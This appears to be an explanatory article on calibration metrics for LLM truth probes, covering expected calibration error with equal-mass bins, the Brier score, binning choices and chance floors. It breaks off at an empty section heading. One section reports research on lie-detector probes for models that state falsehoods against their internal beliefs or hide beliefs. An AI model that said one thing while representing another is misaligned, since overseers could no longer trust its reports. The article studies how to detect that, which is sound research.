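# Calibration metrics for truth probes: expected calibration error with equal-mass bins and the Brier score

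## Truth probes, the probabilities they report, and what calibration means

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a large language model's activations as input and outputs a probability, such as 0.9, that a statement or answer is true. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) of the text it processes. Researchers build truth probes because language models often produce fluent but false text, and because the activations sometimes contain information about truth that the output text lacks.

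Calibration is the agreement between a probe's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated probe assigns 0.7 to a thousand statements, about 700 of them are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over groups of predictions. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and it also reflects qualities other than calibration. Both scores require deciding what the probe's output is a probability of, which depends on how the probe works.

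### How a truth probe is built

A truth probe is a classifier trained on statements already known to be true or false. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used statements on six topics, such as "The salmon is a fish" (true) and "The Spanish word 'con' means 'to speak'" (false), along with negated versions. They ran each statement through a language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, and saved the activation vector at the last token from one chosen layer. Each vector was labeled 1 for true or 0 for false. The classifier is trained on a random 70% of these labeled vectors and tested on the rest. It receives only the vectors, not the text, and the language model stays unchanged throughout.

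The last token is the usual choice because information in these models flows only forward, so the activation there can draw on every earlier word. In "The earth is round", for example, the activation at "The" contains nothing about roundness. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the idea by swapping activations. They took a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the statement's final word and the punctuation after it. The exact position seems to matter little. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried both the full stop and the token before it and found not much difference.

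Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to fixing the token position in advance. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added, and a model may not carry the signal from that word to the end of a longer sentence. Their probe searches over every token in the statement.

To choose a layer, Bao and colleagues divided the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within each group, and took the layer with the highest ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from zero. When they trained the same classifiers on a copy of the model with random weights, the classifiers did little better than guessing, so the signal comes from what the model learned in training and not from the classifier.

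Some probes judge answers instead of statements. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on question-and-answer pairs labeled correct or incorrect, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now old models.

### Four probes and where their numbers come from

Bao and colleagues compared four classifiers. Here h is the activation vector and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

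Logistic regression computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps the weighted sum of the entries of h, plus a constant, to a value between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the observed labels as probable as possible, so the output is an estimate of a probability, but it can be badly wrong. Activation vectors have thousands of entries, so there may well be a plane that perfectly separates the true training items from the false ones. In that case, doubling w and b always improves the fit, because it pushes every training output closer to its label, 0 or 1. Unless training penalizes large weights, they keep growing, and the probe ends up giving probabilities near 0 or 1 to new items that it cannot classify that reliably.

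The multi-layer perceptron is a small neural network. Bao and colleagues used one with three hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units. Like logistic regression, it learns from the labels to output a probability, but its decision boundaries can be curved rather than flat. This flexibility makes it even easier to fit the training items with unwarranted confidence.

A linear support vector machine finds the plane with the widest possible margin between true and false items. For a new item, it outputs a signed distance from that plane, such as −1.3 or 2.4, not a probability. Bao and colleagues converted these distances to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores.

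The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark proposed, needs no iterative training. Its direction is θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements, and its output is p = σ(θ·h). This procedure never compares p with a label, and p depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose θ·h = 1 for some statement, so that p = 0.73. If every activation in the model were twice as large, θ and h would both double, so θ·h would be 4 and p would rise to 0.98, even though the order of the statements and the evidence would be the same.

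Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version for test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, p = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. This version coincides with linear discriminant analysis. The correction removes the dependence on units. It also gives the exact probability of truth if true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the two classes are equally common, and the zero point lies halfway between the two class averages. There is no general reason to expect all these conditions to hold for a language model's activations, especially on a new kind of question.

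*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes logistic regression and mass-mean probing as methods that each yield a vector θ, with the plane θ·h = 0 separating items classed as true from those classed as false. Classification uses only the sign of θ·h, but the probability also depends on its magnitude. Two probes can therefore classify every item the same way and still assign very different probabilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object more generally that passing a distance through a sigmoid (σ) puts it between 0 and 1 but does not make it calibrated.

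### Calibration and discrimination

Draw an item at random from some population of statements. Let P be the probe's output for it, and let Y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The probe is calibrated on that population if

E[Y | P = p] = p for every value p that the probe outputs.

In words, the expected label given a score of p equals p. Because Y is either 0 or 1, the left-hand side is the share of true statements among those scored p. Calibration depends on the population of statements as well as the probe, so a probe that is calibrated on statements about cities can be badly miscalibrated on exam questions, even though its weights are the same.

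A test set rarely contains many items with exactly the same score, so in practice evaluators group items with similar scores. A calibration curve plots one point per group, with the mean predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of true items on the vertical axis. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. A group with a mean probability of 0.9 in which only 70% of items are true falls below the diagonal. An overconfident probe's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, because items rated almost certainly false are true more often than predicted, and items rated almost certainly true are true less often. An underconfident probe's curve is steeper than the diagonal.

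Liu and colleagues drew such a plot for GPT-J, with larger dots for larger groups, to compare their probes with the probabilities that the model itself assigned to answers. The probes' dots lay closer to the diagonal. They point out that this comparison favors the probes, which learn from many labeled examples, while the model answers without seeing any.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate true items from false ones, regardless of the scores' scale. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. For example, doubling the activations in the mass-mean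 example would change every probability but not the AUROC.

Two small cases show how far the qualities can come apart.

A probe that reports 0.51 for every true statement and 0.49 for every false one has an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every statement correctly. But its calibration is very poor. All of the statements given 0.51 are true and none of those given 0.49 are, so the gap between the reported probability and the actual fraction of true statements is 0.49 in both groups. A user who took the probabilities literally would expect the probe's classifications to be right only about half the time.

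If 60% of the statements in a test set are true, a probe that outputs 0.6 for every statement is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 60% of the statements given 0.6 are true. But the probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. The share of true statements in a test set is called the base rate, and anyone who knows it can build this probe without looking inside the language model.

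Relabeling 0.51 as 1 and 0.49 as 0 fixes the first probe completely, if new items follow the same pattern as the old ones. The constant probe's fault is more serious, because no relabeling can fix a probe that gives every statement the same probability.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model holds no firm information about the statement or that the probe cannot pick up the information that is there. They say one cannot tell these apart without calibration. Calibration against facts is not enough, however, because the constant probe, which outputs 0.5 for every statement, is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half true, however much information the model's activations contain. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of discrimination and evidence from other probes on the same activations.

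### The probability of "true" and confidence in the chosen label

So far we have considered the probability that the label is "true". Calibration can also be assessed for the label the probe assigns, which is "true" if p is at least 0.5 and "false" otherwise. The confidence in that label is p for items labeled true and 1 − p for items labeled false, so this confidence is never below 0.5. Calibration then means that about 90% of the labels assigned with confidence 0.9 are correct.

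These can give different results for the same probe. Suppose the probe assigns 0.1 to half the items, of which 20% are true, and 0.9 to the other half, all of which are true.

| Stated probability of "true" | Share actually true | Gap | Chosen label | Confidence | Share of choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | false | 0.9 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.1 | true | 0.9 | 100% |

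The calibration error is 0.1 when measured on the probability of "true", because that probability is off by 0.1 in each half of the items. It is 0 when measured on confidence in the chosen label. Every item then has a confidence of 0.9, so all of them fall into one group, and 90% of the labels in that group are correct. The probe is correct on 80% of the items it labels "false" and 100% of those it labels "true", so it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second, and the two errors cancel.

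The average stated probability here is 0.5, but 60% of the items are true, so the probe's probabilities are consistently too low. Confidence calibration cannot reveal this bias because it pools items called true with items called false. The bias matters to someone who, for example, accepts only items that score 0.9 or more.

A probe that is calibrated on the probability of "true" is also calibrated on confidence, but the converse does not hold. If items given 0.9 are true 90% of the time and items given 0.1 are false 90% of the time, the probe's choices are correct 90% of the time in any mixture of the two. A low calibration error computed on confidence is therefore a weaker result than one computed on the probability of "true".

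Papers do not always make clear which version they report. In their main text, Bao and colleagues describe the error within a bin as the difference between accuracy and confidence, which suggests they used the probability of the chosen label. But their appendix describes the mean predicted probability and the fraction of truthful predictions, which suggests they used the probability of "true". Comparing their figures with someone else's requires knowing which one they used.

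### Facts or beliefs as the label

All these definitions take Y to be a fact about the world. But much of the interest in truth probes comes from wanting to know what the model itself represents as true, which researchers call its belief. A probe that could detect belief might expose a model whose output contradicts what it represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann argue, for two separate reasons, that a probe trained and tested on factual labels is not guaranteed to detect belief.

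A probe learns to predict the label, and on any usable data set many properties other than truth go along with the label, because researchers can only label statements that are clear and settled. For such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" or "true and free of negation". A probe that had learned any of these instead would score just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that something like this does happen. On LLaMA 30b, an early 2023 model, their probes classified 81 to 83% of a set of scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Further training on the positive originals and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53 and 60%.

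Bao and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They found that simple probes carry over to negation better in more capable models, and conclude that the inconsistency came from the language models, not the probes. However, their threshold for success was low, an AUROC above 0.5. The point about coinciding properties also holds even if they are right, because negation is only the easiest of those properties to test.

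The other reason applies even to a probe with excellent probabilities. Training rewards a probe for turning activations into accurate probabilities, whether or not these match any degree of belief in the model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a person who forecasts stock prices accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts rest entirely on the uncle's advice but are the opposite of what he thinks.

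Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.9 on a batch of claims, 70% of which are true. A probe that read this confidence exactly would output 0.9 and have a calibration error of 0.2. A probe that had learned to correct the model's overconfidence would output 0.7 and have an error of 0, but it would misreport the model's belief. A score against facts therefore tests the model's knowledge and the probe together, and the score alone can't show which of them caused an error. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add the case in which the model has no belief to read. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model trained on data that never mentioned Bissau may have no internal representation of whether the statement is true. A probe with only two labels, true and false, must still assign it a probability.

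Recent experiments have deliberately separated fact from belief. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose views contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight published probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's views. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested probes on 13 models trained so that their hidden beliefs could be verified in their written reasoning. Activation probes that had worked on models prompted to lie performed much worse on these models, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The verification favored beliefs that appear in written reasoning,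 so the result may not extend to beliefs that don't.

One defense of factual labels is that they match what a user needs. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer wants to know how often answers with that score turn out to be right. If the probe does well by correcting the model's errors, that helps the user too. Bao and colleagues use a probe this way when they keep only the sampled answers it scores above 0.5. Among the critics, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) concede part of this point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accepting that trusting an AI system need not involve inspecting its internals where its uncertainty estimates are robust and reliable.

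Their later paper also uses factual labels to study belief. It proposes four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence across logically related statements, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing output. Accuracy is tested against known facts, with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score for degrees of belief. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to check than truth. The accuracy requirement covers only questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, where fact and belief nearly coincide and either can serve as the label.

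Such questions are a poor test of calibration. If a model ought to know every answer, nearly all its probabilities should be close to 0 or 1, and the middle of the scale goes untested. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote adding claims that no model could have grounds to believe or disbelieve, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. These would test whether the probe outputs something near 0.5 when it should. Testing the rest of the range requires questions that models get right some of the time, and on these a model's belief often differs from the fact.

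The user's reply is also limited to questions similar to those on which someone has checked the probe against known answers. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted opinion, since language models learn largely by imitating human text. A popular misconception could then receive a high score, which would count as correct if the test labels contained the same misconception. Reading the model's belief would be most useful on questions that no human can yet answer, but those questions have no labels to score the probe against.

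## Expected calibration error with equal-mass bins

A calibration curve shows where a probe's probabilities are too high or too low, but a single number makes it easier to compare two probes. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points of the curve and the diagonal. Its value depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions into bins. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, while equal-width bins each span the same width of probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9, however many predictions fall in them.

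### The calculation

Suppose a probe has scored n statements. Let pᵢ be its probability that statement i is true, and let yᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. ECE with N equal-mass bins takes four steps:

1. Sort the statements by p, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into N bins of n/N statements each.
3. For each bin b, compute the mean probability x_b and the share of true statements t_b.
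4. Take the absolute gap |t_b − x_b| in each bin and average the N gaps.

As a formula,

ECE = (1/N) Σ_b |t_b − x_b|.

Take 20 statements and four bins. To keep the arithmetic simple, the five statements in each bin all have the same probability.

| Bin | Mean probability | True statements | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
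| 3 | 0.70 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15)/4 = 0.125, so the stated probabilities are off by 12.5 percentage points on average. The probe is overconfident, because its low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high. An underconfident probe could also have an ECE of 0.125, since the absolute value discards the direction of each gap, so the curve is needed to distinguish the two.

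The general formula, which works for bins of any size, weights each gap by the share of statements in its bin. If bin b holds n_b statements, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |t_b − x_b|.

With equal-mass bins, n_b = n/N, so every weight is 1/N and the formula reduces to the plain average. But n is not always a multiple of N. For example, Bao and colleagues tested their probes on 998 summaries of news articles, which do not divide evenly into ten bins. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets bin sizes differ by at most one, which would split the 998 summaries into eight bins of 100 and two of 99. The weights would be 0.1002 and 0.0992, so the plain and weighted averages would be almost identical.

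Another way to write the same quantity makes the effect of the bins easier to see. Multiplying a bin's gap by its size gives the absolute value of the summed errors in that bin, so

ECE = (1/n) Σ_b |Σ_{i in b} (yᵢ − pᵢ)|.

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin but add up across bins. With a single bin, the 20 statements would have an ECE of 0, because the average probability is 0.5 and half of the statements are true. For any choice of bins, the ECE is at least the absolute difference between the average probability and the fraction of statements that are true.

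A variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √[(1/N) Σ_b (t_b − x_b)²].

For the 20 statements, the root-mean-square version of the ECE is 0.127, just above the ECE, because the four bins have gaps of similar size. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. If two bins had gaps of 0.25 and the other two had none, the ECE would still be 0.125, but the root-mean-square version would rise to 0.177.

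### From equal-width to equal-mass bins

ECE originally used equal-width bins. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, credit the metric to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues and describe its bin widths as fixed. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, take the weighted formula with equal-width bins from Guo and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In 2019 Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error, which sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Kissling and colleagues use it with 20 bins, and their version is the same as equal-mass ECE.

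Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used equal-mass bins but kept the name ECE. They sorted the probabilities that language models assign to their own answers, rather than the outputs of probes, then split them into ten groups of equal size and averaged the absolute gaps. They note that other researchers had called this quantity the mean absolute deviation calibration error. The calculation therefore has at least three names, including ECE, which also refers to a different calculation.

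Kadavath and colleagues also reported a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which they considered better founded in theory but less widely used. On BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, its trends across model sizes looked much like those of the ECE.

Their paper also shows how much the ECE depends on which predictions go into the bins. Their calibration curves include the probability of every answer option in a multiple-choice question, but their ECE includes only the option that the model rated most likely. They describe this as the convention and note that it makes the ECE larger. This is probably because most questions have several wrong options with probabilities near 0. Including them would add tiny gaps between probability and accuracy, which would pull the average down.

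Bao and colleagues applied the formula to truth probes. They write it with the same notation as Kadavath and colleagues, although they cite no source for it, and they also use ten bins. One of their test sets comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They drew 50 questions per subject and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer, which gives 5,700 items, or 570 per bin.

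A truth probe has no list of options, so the choice is between the probability of "true", which Bao and colleagues' appendix suggests, and confidence in the chosen label, which their main text suggests. The appendix version is more likely, because it is more specific and fits their definition of the Brier score. In that definition, they call pᵢ "the confidence reported by the probe" and compare it with the item's true-or-false label, not with whether the probe classified the item correctly, so "confidence" in their usage can mean the probability of "true". Checking their public code might settle the question.

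For the 20 statements above, both versions give 0.125 with two bins, because the probe is equally overconfident about the statements it classifies as true and those it classifies as false.

### Skewed scores

Equal-mass bins are most useful when most scores fall in a small part of the scale. This is common with truth probes, since a logistic regression trained without a penalty on large weights gives most items probabilities near 0 or 1.

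Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.92 to 50 statements, all of them true, and 0.98 to another 50, of which 45 are true. It is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second. It also ranks the two groups in the wrong order, because the statements with the higher score are true less often.

With ten equal-width bins, every statement falls in the bin from 0.9 to 1. The mean probability there is 0.95 and 95 of the 100 statements are true, so the ECE is 0 even though both groups are miscalibrated. Two equal-mass bins separate the groups. In one, the mean probability is 0.92 and all of the statements are true. In the other, the mean is 0.98 and 90% are true. The mean probability differs from the true share by 0.08 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.08.

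Equal-mass bins also avoid nearly empty bins, because each bin holds the same number of statements. An equal-width bin with only three statements can have a large gap by chance. The weighting keeps that gap from affecting the ECE much, but the bin's point still looks as reliable as the others on the calibration curve.

The drawback of equal-mass bins is poor resolution where scores are sparse. Suppose another probe scores 1,000 statements, 900 of them above 0.9. The remaining 100 consist of 50 statements at 0.2, of which 20 are true, and 50 at 0.7, of which 25 are true. The true shares are 40% and 50%, so the probabilities are 0.2 too low in the first group and 0.2 too high in the second. With ten equal-mass bins, all 100 statements fall in the lowest bin. Its mean probability is 0.45 and its true share is 45%, so its gap is 0. On the curve, the bin appears as a point on the diagonal at 0.45,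 a probability the probe gave to no statement. Ten equal-width bins would separate the two groups, which together would add 0.02 to the ECE.

This can leave a large part of the scale untested. When Kissling and colleagues plotted calibration curves with 20 equal-mass bins, their simplest confidence measure produced too few low scores for the curves to cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

Which bins are better depends on how the probe will be used. If someone will act on the probe's typical outputs, equal-mass bins are better because they are narrowest where outputs are most common. If the uncertain cases matter most, for example when outputs between 0.3 and 0.7 go to a human reviewer, the evaluator should check calibration in that range separately, because equal-mass bins may group those outputs with ones outside it.

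### Ties

Another weakness of equal-mass bins appears when many predictions have exactly the same value. Sorting does not determine the order of tied predictions, but cutting the list into equal parts may put some of them in one bin and some in the next.

The 100 statements at 0.92 and 0.98 show the effect. With ten equal-mass bins, the statements at 0.92 fill the first five bins. All of them are true, so each of these bins has a gap of 0.08. The statements at 0.98 fill the other five bins, and the result depends on where the five false ones end up:

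- If each of the five bins receives one false statement, each has a true share of 0.9 and a gap of 0.08. The ECE is 0.08.
- If one bin receives all five, its true share is 0.5 and its gap is 0.48. The other four bins contain only true statements and have gaps of 0.02. The ten gaps add up to 0.96, so the ECE is 0.096.

The two results come from the same probe, scores and labels, yet one is 20% higher than the other. The higher value can arise in practice because many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. If a data file lists all the true statements before the false ones, the tied false statements stay together. Sorting pairs of probability and label can also group them, because the routine may use the label to break ties.

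Keeping tied items in the same bin removes the ambiguity. The bins then differ in size, so the evaluator must use the weighted formula instead of the plain average. In the example, this leaves two bins of 50 and an ECE of 0.08. The evaluator can also replace each tied item's label with the average label of its tied group before cutting the list. This also gives 0.08 and keeps the bins equal in size.

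Exact ties should be rare for most truth probes, because activations vary almost continuously. The main exception is a probe with extreme scores, since in 32-bit arithmetic the logistic function σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17. A mass-mean probe could easily pass that point, because its scores depend on the scale of the activations. Sorting by z instead of by the rounded probability restores the order. Rounding stored probabilities to two decimal places also creates ties, and the original order is then lost.

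Ties are much more common when the scores don't come from a probe. One confidence measure that Kissling and colleagues use is the share of five rephrased prompts on which a model gives the same answer. They did not report adaptive calibration error for this measure because it can take only five values.

### Both kinds of bin on the same predictions

Dai and Wang directly compare equal-width and equal-mass bins, though for verbalized confidence rather than probes. Verbalized confidence is the probability a model states in words or digits when asked how sure it is. They asked models to answer questions and then rate their confidence on different scales, including 0 to 100 and 0 to 20, and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. For two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick, they computed the ECE on MMLU questions with ten equal-width bins and with ten equal-mass bins.

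| Model | Confidence scale | Equal-width ECE | Equal-mass ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

Within each row, the answers and confidence ratings are identical, so the difference comes only from the binning. On the 0–100 scale, the binning changes the ECE by about a third.

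The equal-mass value is lower in every row, whereas it was higher in the example with 0.92 and 0.98. Both are possible because errors that cancel out in one kind of bin may not cancel out in the other. An equal-mass ECE can be lower only if some equal-mass bin mixes underconfident and overconfident answers that the equal-width bins keep apart, as happened with the statements at 0.2 and 0.7. A lower ECE is therefore not evidence that equal-mass bins are more accurate.

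Equal-mass bins also weaken one of Dai and Wang's reasons for recommending the 0–20 scale, which is that it produces a lower ECE. With equal-width bins, switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowers the ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With equal-mass bins, it lowers the ECE by only 0.003 for each. That is too small to rely on, since they report both 0.054 and 0.051, in different tables, for what should be the same equal-width calculation for GPT-5.2 on the 0–20 scale. The choice of bins does not affect their main argument for the shorter scale, which uses a measure of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

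Tied ratings complicate these figures. On the 0–100 scale, the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, averaged over three data sets. GPT-5.2 answered 95 on about 41% of the 1,000 MMLU questions. With ten equal-mass bins of 100 answers, at least three bins must contain only answers rated 95. Dai and Wang do not say how they ordered the tied answers.

Equal-width bins also have trouble with such data, because many answers can fall on a bin boundary. LLaMA-4-Maverick's most common rating was 90, which it gave on about a third of the MMLU questions, and 0.9 is a boundary when there are ten bins. Kong and colleagues assign boundary values to the lower bin, which would group these answers with those between 0.8 and 0.9. The opposite rule would group them with the answers rated 95 and 100, and the rule used is often left out of papers.

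The differences for truth probes may well be smaller, because their scores are rarely tied. But errors within a bin can cancel even without ties, and probe scores can be just as skewed. Bao and colleagues report only the equal-mass version, so we cannot tell from their results how much the choice of binning matters for their probes.

### The number of bins

The number of bins, N, determines how much cancellation the ECE allows. If an evaluator splits an existing bin in two, the ECE can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, because errors that used to cancel within the bin may now count separately. For the 20 statements, the result ranges from 0 to 0.345:

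| Number of bins | Statements per bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.345 |

The expected calibration error is the same with two bins as with four because no errors cancel when each half is a single bin. The probabilities are too low for both statement groups in the lower half and too high for both in the upper half.

With one statement per bin, the ECE no longer measures calibration. The share of true statements in each bin is either 0 or 1, so the gap is the distance between the probability and the label. Even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above 0 unless all its probabilities are 0 or 1. For example, a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement in a half-true test set is perfectly calibrated but has an ECE of 0.5.

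Choosing N is therefore a compromise. With few bins, calibration errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, but with many, each bin holds so few statements that its average confidence and accuracy differ by chance. These chance differences raise the ECE because the metric takes their absolute values.

The effect can be noticeable even within the usual range. For verbalized confidence on the 0–100 scale with equal-width bins, Dai and Wang report these values on MMLU:

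| Model | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

Going from 10 bins to 20 raises the ECE by about a quarter for both models. (Dai and Wang's text gives the largest difference for GPT-5.2 as about 13%, which does not match their table.) Some increase was to be expected, since the 20 equal-width bins are the original ten cut in half. Going from 10 bins to 15 could also lower the ECE, because the new boundaries fall inside the old bins and some answers are grouped with answers from a different old bin.

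There is no standard value of N. Kadavath and colleagues and Bao and colleagues use 10, and Kissling and colleagues use 20. Kong and colleagues try 10, 15 and the cube root of the number of test items, rounded down. The cube root gives 10 bins for their 1,221 commonsense questions and 17 for the 5,700 questions in a corrected version of MMLU. Because N then grows more slowly than the test set, a larger test set gives both more bins and more items in each.

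A sensible check is to repeat a comparison with several binning choices and see whether the conclusion holds. Kong and colleagues did this for a method that recalibrates the probabilities language models give to their answers. The method lowered the ECE with all three bin counts and both kinds of bin. It also lowered SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a weighted average over neighboring scores, for each of three models on each of three benchmarks. In Dai and Wang's results, the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE and the 0–100 scale the highest at every bin count they tried.

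In both studies, the rankings were thus more stable than the values. An ECE of 0.08 for a probe in one paper and 0.10 for a probe in another could differ only because one was computed with 10 bins and the other with 20. Even when two probes are tested in the same way, their ranking under one choice of bins may not hold under another, especially if their scores are distributed differently.

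## How large an expected calibration error chance alone produces

Even a perfectly calibrated probe has an ECE above 0 on a finite test set. Suppose such a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 statements. On average 70 of them will be true, but one test set may contain 66 true statements and another 74. In both cases, the gap between the probe's probability and the fraction of true statements is 0.04. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so gaps with opposite signs don't cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives this as the reason binned ECE overestimates calibration error, and adds that the size of the overestimate may differ between models.

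An ECE of 0.03 can therefore mean slight miscalibration or none. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know what ECE a calibrated probe would get on the same test set.

### The chance floor

Consider a bin of m statements that all have probability p, and assume that the probe is calibrated and the labels are independent. The share of true statements then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). If the variation is roughly normal, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation:

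expected gap ≈ 0.80 √(p(1 − p)/m).

For the 100 statements at 0.7, this gives 0.037.

The ECE averages these gaps over bins. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is π/8, or about 0.393, because its graph is a half circle of radius ½. Multiplying by 0.798 gives

expected ECE ≈ 0.313/√m = 0.313 √(N/n)

for n items in N equal-mass bins. Halving this floor takes four times as many items. Individual test sets scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.25/√n. With ten bins, the values are:

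| Test items | Items per bin | Average ECE from chance | Value exceeded in 1 test set out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| 5,700 | 570 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The ECE expected from chance alone grows with the number of bins. For 1,000 items, it is 0.022 with five bins and 0.070 with 50. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) shows the same growth for a neural network that estimates, among other things, how many servers a simulated queue has. On 1,000 test cases, going from 5 equal-width bins to 50, with nothing else changed, raised the network's ECE from 0.025 to 0.059. The ECE expected from chance rose from 0.019 to 0.056, and at every bin count the observed ECE stayed within the range that chance would produce in 95% of cases.

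Scores near 0 and 1 lower the floor, because p(1 − p) is small there. If every score were 0.05 or 0.95, 1,000 items in ten bins would give a floor of about 0.017 instead of 0.031. If every score were close to 0.5, the floor would be about 0.040, the highest possible value for bins of that size. Two calibrated probes tested on the same items can therefore have different average ECEs because their scores are distributed differently.

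The normal approximation is less reliable for scores near 0 or 1. A common rule of thumb, which the paper on simulators also gives, is that a bin should have at least five expected true items and five expected false ones. A bin therefore needs at least 100 items at a score of 0.95 and 500 at 0.99. For a bin of 100 items at 0.999, the formula gives an expected gap of 0.0025, while the exact binomial value is 0.0018.

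Chance alone also produces a nonzero root-mean-square ECE, even for a calibrated predictor. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the expected squared calibration error of such a predictor when its scores are evenly spread, which is about N/(6n) for N bins and n items. With ten bins and 1,000 items, the square root of this is 0.041.

### Why the floor cannot simply be subtracted

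Chance adds less to the ECE when a probe is badly calibrated. Suppose a bin has 100 items with scores near 0.5, so the share of true items has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the actual gap between the mean score and the expected share is 0, the measured gap averages 0.040. It averages 0.058 if the actual gap is 0.05, and 0.101 if the actual gap is 0.10. When the actual gap is much larger than the noise, the measured gap almost always has the same sign, so upward and downward fluctuations cancel in the average. Subtracting 0.04 from every measured value would therefore be right only for the calibrated probe.

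This bias also distorts comparisons. If recalibration reduced the true gap from 0.10 to 0 in every such bin, the measured ECE would fall by only 0.061. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found that, in simulated models, the bias was worse for perfectly calibrated models than for mediocre ones, which makes measured improvements in calibration unreliable.

### What wide bins hide

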